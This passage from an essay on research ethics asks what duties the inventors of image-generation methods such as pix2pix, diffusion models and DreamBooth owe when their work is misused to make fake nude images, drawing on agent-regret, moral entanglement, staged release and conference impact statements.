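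One objection is that Kuhlau and colleagues were writing about weapons that could kill thousands. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) suggests counting a technology as dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. A fake nude harms one person, though many people have now been harmed this way. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) gives the better answer that oversight should increase with risk. On that view, a lesser harm calls for lighter duties, such as a warning, rather than none.

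A more serious objection is that the criteria treat the scientist as a gatekeeper. *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an article on data management in the life sciences, criticizes such discussions for picturing findings as separate packets that travel along straight lines. Machine-learning methods don't travel that way. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that seem innocent separately become dangerous together. DreamBooth's inventors posted their paper three days after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public. Stable Diffusion could not draw an abuser's classmate without DreamBooth, which was itself of little use to him without an open model. An inventor who considers only her own paper will miss such combinations, so she should also look at what is already public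 or about to be.

### Duties without fault

If an inventor took all reasonable care and somebody still used her method to make a fake nude, is anything left for her to do?

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would expect the driver to feel differently from a bystander about the death, and would think less of him if he shrugged and said, correctly, that he had done nothing wrong. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Someone who has it regrets the event as something they did, and often wants to make up for it. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes it as a kind of distress over bad consequences that we caused without being morally responsible for them, which raises the question of whether the feeling is reasonable.

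Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan (2025) apply the idea to science in *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results*. They argue that if researchers and ethics committees were diligent in predicting and reducing misuse, their only remaining responsibility is to show agent-regret. This requires little of the inventor, and the victim may have no use for the regret of someone she has never heard of.

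Goetze (2022) asks for more in *Mind the Gap*. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they didn't pour it. Goetze says the parents are morally entangled with the child's behaviour, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Someone entangled with a harm has reason to take on some of the duties of a person at fault, such as apologising, explaining and making repairs.

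Goetze's main case is a military drone that selects its own targets and kills a child. Its developers may not be to blame, but Goetze thinks they are entangled with what it did for two reasons. They chose the training data, set the training goal and decided when training was finished, so their intentions are built into the drone's behaviour. As professionals, they are also in the best position to anticipate and correct such harms. The account is attractive because it explains why developers should do something for the victims without claiming they were at fault.

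In the case of a fake nude, though, other people built the model and the user chose the harm. The user's choice alone does not remove the inventor's connection to that harm. Goetze's examples include the parents of an adult who commits a violent crime. Although the crime is entirely their child's own, we might still expect the parents to do more than condemn it. But those parents helped form the person who did it. An inventor had no influence on the user's character, so she can be entangled with his act only through the tool he used.

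That connection is weak for the inventor of a general method. She designed a procedure that makes a model better at imitating whatever pictures a builder supplies, but she did not pick the training pictures or decide when the model was good enough, and Goetze's argument relies mostly on those choices. DreamBooth's inventors have a closer connection, because an abuser who uses their method to depict a classmate is relying on exactly what they designed it to do, though the model builder's connection is closer still.

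The fake nude also involves less of the uncertainty that gives rise to entanglement, because somebody chose to make it, whereas nobody chose the death in the drone case. If a thief steals a lorry and runs down a child, the lorry's owner may feel dreadful for years. We would understand if the inventor of that type of engine felt a twinge on reading the news, but we wouldn't think worse of one who felt nothing.

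Goetze also says the reasons to take responsibility are stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. This is plausible for parents. For inventors, it would mean that a researcher famous for a method owes more than a co-author who contributed just as much and then left the field. It would also mean that either could owe less by caring less about the work. It would be better to base any extra duty of the famous researcher on her greater influence.

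One of Goetze's arguments still applies in this case. Victims need help, and they may have good reason to avoid the person who wronged them, as the young woman in Tennessee has good reason to avoid her former friend. This is a reason for somebody else to help, but it applies no more to the inventor of diffusion models than to the app's maker.

The political philosopher David Miller tackled that question directly in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He lists six connections that can give people remedial responsibility for a bad situation:

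- They are morally to blame for the situation.
- They are "outcome responsible", meaning that the result is properly theirs to bear even if they are not to blame, as a gambler's losses are.
- They helped to cause it.
- They benefited from it.
- They are able to fix it.
- They belong to the same community as the victim.

Miller offers no formula for weighing these connections and thinks we have to judge which is strongest. A careful inventor clearly has a causal connection, though a remote one. She may have benefited from the method's success, but not from the abuse. Her outcome responsibility is doubtful, because other people's decisions did so much to determine the result. The deployer has nearly all the connections, so the duty to help a particular victim should fall on it long before it falls on the inventor. After the stepfather in the Wyoming case died, for example, it would have been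 strange to turn to Ho and colleagues before xAI.

The inventor's ability to help is a better ground for a duty than her entanglement, which would support an apology that most victims have no reason to want. She can't take a picture down, but she may be one of the few people who know how to tell whether a model made it. Miller's account therefore supports a duty to contribute technical knowledge.

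The main objection to duties without fault is that they have no natural limit. Diffusion models have been used to make millions of sexual images, and no inventor could explain herself to everyone depicted in them. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them, and says that the degree of entanglement determines which applies. A careful inventor would be dishonest if she accepted fault. She could reasonably assume some obligations to victims in general, rather than to each one, and might meet them by spending some of her time on defences.

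### Credit for the good uses

Goetze thinks responsibility for good and for harm "stand or fall together", and worries that computing professionals accept praise and deflect criticism. This suggests another basis for duties, which is that whoever takes credit for a method's good uses must also answer for its bad ones.

Isola and colleagues called pix2pix "a general-purpose solution" and advertised what artists and hobbyists had made with it. If those uses are evidence of what the method can do, so is DeepNude, an app that used it to generate fake nude images of women.

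The objection is that scientists receive most of their credit for their ideas, not for what people do with them. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. We can admire a proof without crediting its author for every bridge that relies on it, and the author owes no one anything for that admiration.

Praise and blame may not be symmetrical. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had done so intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said the help was intentional. People also thought the chairman deserved a good deal of blame for the harm and very little praise for the benefit. This is evidence of how people judge,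 though their judgments could be mistaken. If they are right, an inventor who is indifferent to both the harmful and the beneficial uses of her method can deserve blame for harms she foresaw without earning any credit for the benefits.

An inventor cannot offset the harm done with her method just by pointing to the good. If she claims other people's good uses of it as achievements of the method, she must in honesty report their bad uses too. If she has made money from those uses, through a company or a licence, she also has a reason to give some of it to victims. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed no such uses in 2014, so their paper creates no obligation of this kind.

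### What inventors can do

*Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (Ehni, 2008) considers four possible duties: stopping the research, studying how people could misuse it, informing the authorities and not publishing. Inventors of image-generation methods have slightly more options.

| Step | Cost to the inventor | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a different topic | Small between two projects, very large for someone who leaves a field | Small if others carry on |
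| Holding back code or a trained model | Small, though others find the results harder to check | A delay of anything from weeks to years |
| Publishing a warning | An afternoon | Small alone, larger if builders act on it |
| Working on detection or other defences | Months | Moderate, and it fades as generators improve |
| Speaking in public or advising legislators | Days | Large for a famous inventor, small for most |
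| Helping victims | Varies | Large for the few people it reaches |

Inventors can best decide whether to pursue a topic before the work starts. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025) argues for early checks because AI is hard to govern later. Heather Douglas says in Upworthy Science that researchers are responsible for which projects they pursue as well as which results they publish. But few projects are so bad that nobody should do them. In 2005 a group of the world's science academies said that scientists should refuse research that has "only harmful consequences", according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. None of the methods behind Stable Diffusion comes close to fitting that description.

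Researchers can choose how much of their work to release. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks what they can share in eight grades, from a bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and a trained model to source code and a finished product. The more they share, the less skill an abuser needs. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that researchers can also choose when to release a system and to whom. They can release it in stages, wait until defences exist, or give access only to people who ask for it.

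Some evidence suggests that withholding code can slow a method's spread, but not reliably. The inventors of Face2Face, a 2016 technique for changing a person's expression in a video, kept their code private, and Ovadya and Whittlestone report that three years later nobody had turned it into an easy product. Google also kept DreamBooth's code private, but the detailed paper, a free model and eager hobbyists were enough for an outside programmer to publish a version that worked with Stable Diffusion within weeks.

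Withholding code can be worthwhile even if it probably won't delay abuse for long. Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, explores comparing options by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abuse of a method would claim 1,000 victims a year, and that withholding the code has a 90% chance of delaying the abuse by two weeks and a 10% chance of delaying it by a year. The expected number of victims spared, or at least harmed later, is 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 135. Most of that comes from the unlikely long delay. Other researchers would have to write their own code, which seems a reasonable burden.

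Staged release suits models better than methods, because an inventor can hold back everything around an idea but can't publish half of the idea and still let others build on it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, but the method was public from the first day. At the end, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some of the credit may belong to the delay, or GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous.

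Defensive work also has limits. *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that anyone could rebuild DeepNude with pix2pix or similar methods. It proposes altering photographs slightly before they are posted, so that such software can't easily turn them into fakes. This could protect a new photograph, but not a yearbook picture that is already online. Detectors help only when viewers might think a fake is real, as one of the Tennessee girls fears college admissions officers will.

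Direct help need not involve the inventor's own method. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture on their own device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to block copies. An expert on images could help such a service recognise cropped or edited copies.

### What conferences have asked of inventors

In 2020 NeurIPS became the first large machine-learning conference to require a statement of broader impact in every paper. Ho and colleagues, one of the most important groups of method inventors, presented their diffusion paper there that year. In their statement, they wrote that generative models had well-known malicious uses and that theirs would make faking pictures easier. Their example was fake images of prominent people for political purposes. They did not mention sexual images, although DeepNude had appeared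 the year before.

The requirement made them consider misuse, which inventors seldom do unprompted. It also shows that a general question easily produces the most familiar answer. A specific question, such as "could someone use this to make sexual images of a real person?", would have taken no longer to answer and been much more likely to bring up the harm that followed.

The statements had little effect on what the conference accepted. Its organisers reported that 13 of the roughly 9,500 submissions went to ethics reviewers and that 4 were rejected on ethical grounds. The process was not necessarily too lenient, since most machine-learning papers are harmless and a few authors may have reconsidered before submitting. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the 2020 statements, concluded that authors had needed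 clearer guidance and better incentives.

ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024. Its template includes a ready-made sentence saying that the work has many potential consequences for society and that none needs highlighting. This is reasonable for a paper on the theory of optimisation, but in a paper on generating realistic people it lets authors meet the requirement without thinking about the consequences.

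*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of misuse in language research, lists ethics boards, education, guidelines and checklists as ways to prevent harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone were more ambitious in 2019. They wanted regular workshops on release, experts whom researchers could ask to evaluate a risky project, and a shared system for vetting people who request access. They pointed out that researchers were deciding which applicants to trust by searching for them on Google.

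By 2026 parts of this exist. Conferences have ethics reviewers, and model-hosting sites let builders approve downloads one by one. Watermarking, which Ovadya and Whittlestone also suggested, is common among companies that run their own generators, though people who run an open model can usually switch it off. But there is still no body that an inventor can routinely ask whether to publish a method, so even a conscientious doctoral student has to guess. The philosopher Frida Kuhlau argued that scientists also need organisational support to take this responsibility, according to Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013).

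### What inventors have done

Joseph Redmon, the lead inventor of YOLO, a fast method for locating objects in pictures, went further than almost anyone in taking responsibility for how his work might be used. In a 2018 paper, he and Ali Farhadi wrote that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it, adding, "We owe the world that much." In February 2020, during an online discussion of the new NeurIPS requirement, he said that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because, although he loved the work, he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

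Two months later other researchers published YOLOv4. Redmon had given up a successful career in the field, and the technology advanced without him. Still, he no longer had to contribute to uses he objected to, and his example gave other researchers a reason to discuss whether to stop too. His decision was admirable, but a duty to do the same would be very hard to defend, because inventors would have to give up so much to protect so few people.

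Hinton left Google at 75 and then used his fame to warn about AI. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in 2024, he warned about surveillance, online fraud, engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and, in the longer term, machines more intelligent than people. He did not mention sexual images, though he can hardly cover every misuse of neural networks. Governments listen to him more than they would to most researchers, so his testimony is probably the most valuable thing he could offer, but so far it has helped other causes more than the victims of fake nudes.

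At an *MIT Technology Review* conference in November 2017, Goodfellow, who was then working at Google on making machine learning more secure, said it had been something of a historical fluke that people could rely on video as evidence. His remark is about fakes deceiving people. That is a real problem, but a woman whose face someone has put into pornography may care much less about whether viewers believe it.

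The pix2pix group has done the most directly relevant work. In 2019 Alexei Efros helped build a detector for faces altered in Photoshop. The next year he and others showed that a detector trained on the output of one image generator could recognise the output of many others. Ho and colleagues cited this result in their impact statement as some reassurance, though they warned that better generators might make detection harder. Jun-Yan Zhu co-wrote the 2024 paper that named sexual harassment as a likely misuse of faster image generation. Neither man had to leave the field or keep a method secret to do this. If the 2016 paper created any obligation, such work is a sensible way to meet it, and it would have been worth doing even if DeepNude's maker had never found the pix2pix code.
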